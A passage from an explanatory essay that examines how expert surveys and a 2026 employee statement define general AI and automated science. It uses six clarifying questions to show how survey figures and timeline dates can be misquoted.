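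The questions about faster progress in AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) also differ in what they assume. In one, the survey asked respondents to assume that high-level machine intelligence exists and estimate the chance that technological progress would then speed up dramatically, for example tenfold. The median answers were 20% within two years and 80% within thirty. Respondents who expected the speed-up to come before machines could do every task could not express that in their answers.

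Another question is whether the feedback loop created by AI systems that do "nearly all research and development" could make progress more than ten times as fast in under five years. Its wording doesn't mention other human work. Of the 299 people who answered, 53% thought the argument had about an even chance or better of being broadly correct. Quoting only the first question could give the impression that experts think general AI must come before any explosion of research, when that order was only an assumption in that question.

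### More careful wordings

Other surveys have settled some of these points in their definitions. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), based on a 2019 survey, defines human-level machine intelligence as machines that are "collectively" able to do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. "Collectively" means that many separate systems can share the work. The definition also specifies its list of tasks, the O*NET database. But machines could meet the definition without reaching that level on almost a tenth of the tasks, which could include much of what only scientists do.

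The newest figures come from an April and May 2026 survey, reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). It defines general AI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every primarily non-physical occupation. The system must do so on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

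The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming that this happens, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, people with a strong record in forecasting tournaments. If someone quotes the 2050 date without that assumption, it sounds like a 50% chance by 2050, but the experts' two medians together imply roughly 40% (0.8 × 0.5).

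This question is about occupations, like the AI Impacts question that produced 2116, but the answers are close to 2047, the date for tasks. That would be expected if physical work accounted for much of the gap between the two dates, but it isn't strong evidence because the respondents were different, the definition allows failure at a tenth of the tasks, and AI had improved a great deal since 2023.

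Even this definition doesn't say exactly which scientists it covers. A mathematician's work is clearly non-physical, but many medical scientists work with their hands for most of the day. In an occupation with 20 non-physical tasks, a system could fail at two and still qualify. Those two could be mentoring and raising money. The forecast is therefore closer to a date for automating most of a scientist's desk work than a date for automating science as a whole.

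### Six questions to ask

Before arguing about a claim that AI will automate science, or must become general first, it helps to ask:

- Which tasks must machines do, and how well?
- In which fields must they do them?
- Does physical work count?
- Must one system do everything, or can many share the work?
- Who sets the goals?
- Is the claim that automated science requires a general AI, could be converted into one, will arrive at about the same time as one, or would follow once one existed?

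*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement signed in July by 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, is a good test case. According to the statement, these companies believe they "could be close to automating AI research", and AI capabilities might then develop faster than anyone can understand or control. The signatories ask the US government to support international work on ways to control the pace.

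The statement is only about AI research, but it's unclear which tasks must be automated. Anthropic's main threshold requires replacing its entire research staff, while OpenAI also accepts a large enough increase in speed, so employees of the two companies could have signed the statement with different achievements in mind. Physical work probably doesn't count, but it would if AI research included making better chips. The statement doesn't specify whether one system or many would do the research, though the risk it describes is much the same either way.

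It also doesn't specify who would set the goals. The request for ways to control the pace assumes that people could still decide how fast to go, but they could do that even if machines did all the research.

The statement makes none of the four claims about general AI outright. It comes closest to conversion, because it raises concerns about what automated AI research might produce. It does not imply that a general AI must come first. One signatory, Shengjia Zhao, goes further and forecasts something like general AI. In a comment published beside the statement, he writes that the leading laboratories are very close to AI that can exceed the best people "on almost every metric of intelligence". Both the statement and his forecast may be right, but a reader who treats his comment as a paraphrase of the statement assumes that automating AI research and building a general AI are the same event.

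The 1,171 signatories could have written more clearly that AI systems may soon do all the research their companies now do on computers, while executives still choose the goals. Perhaps fewer people would have signed that version.
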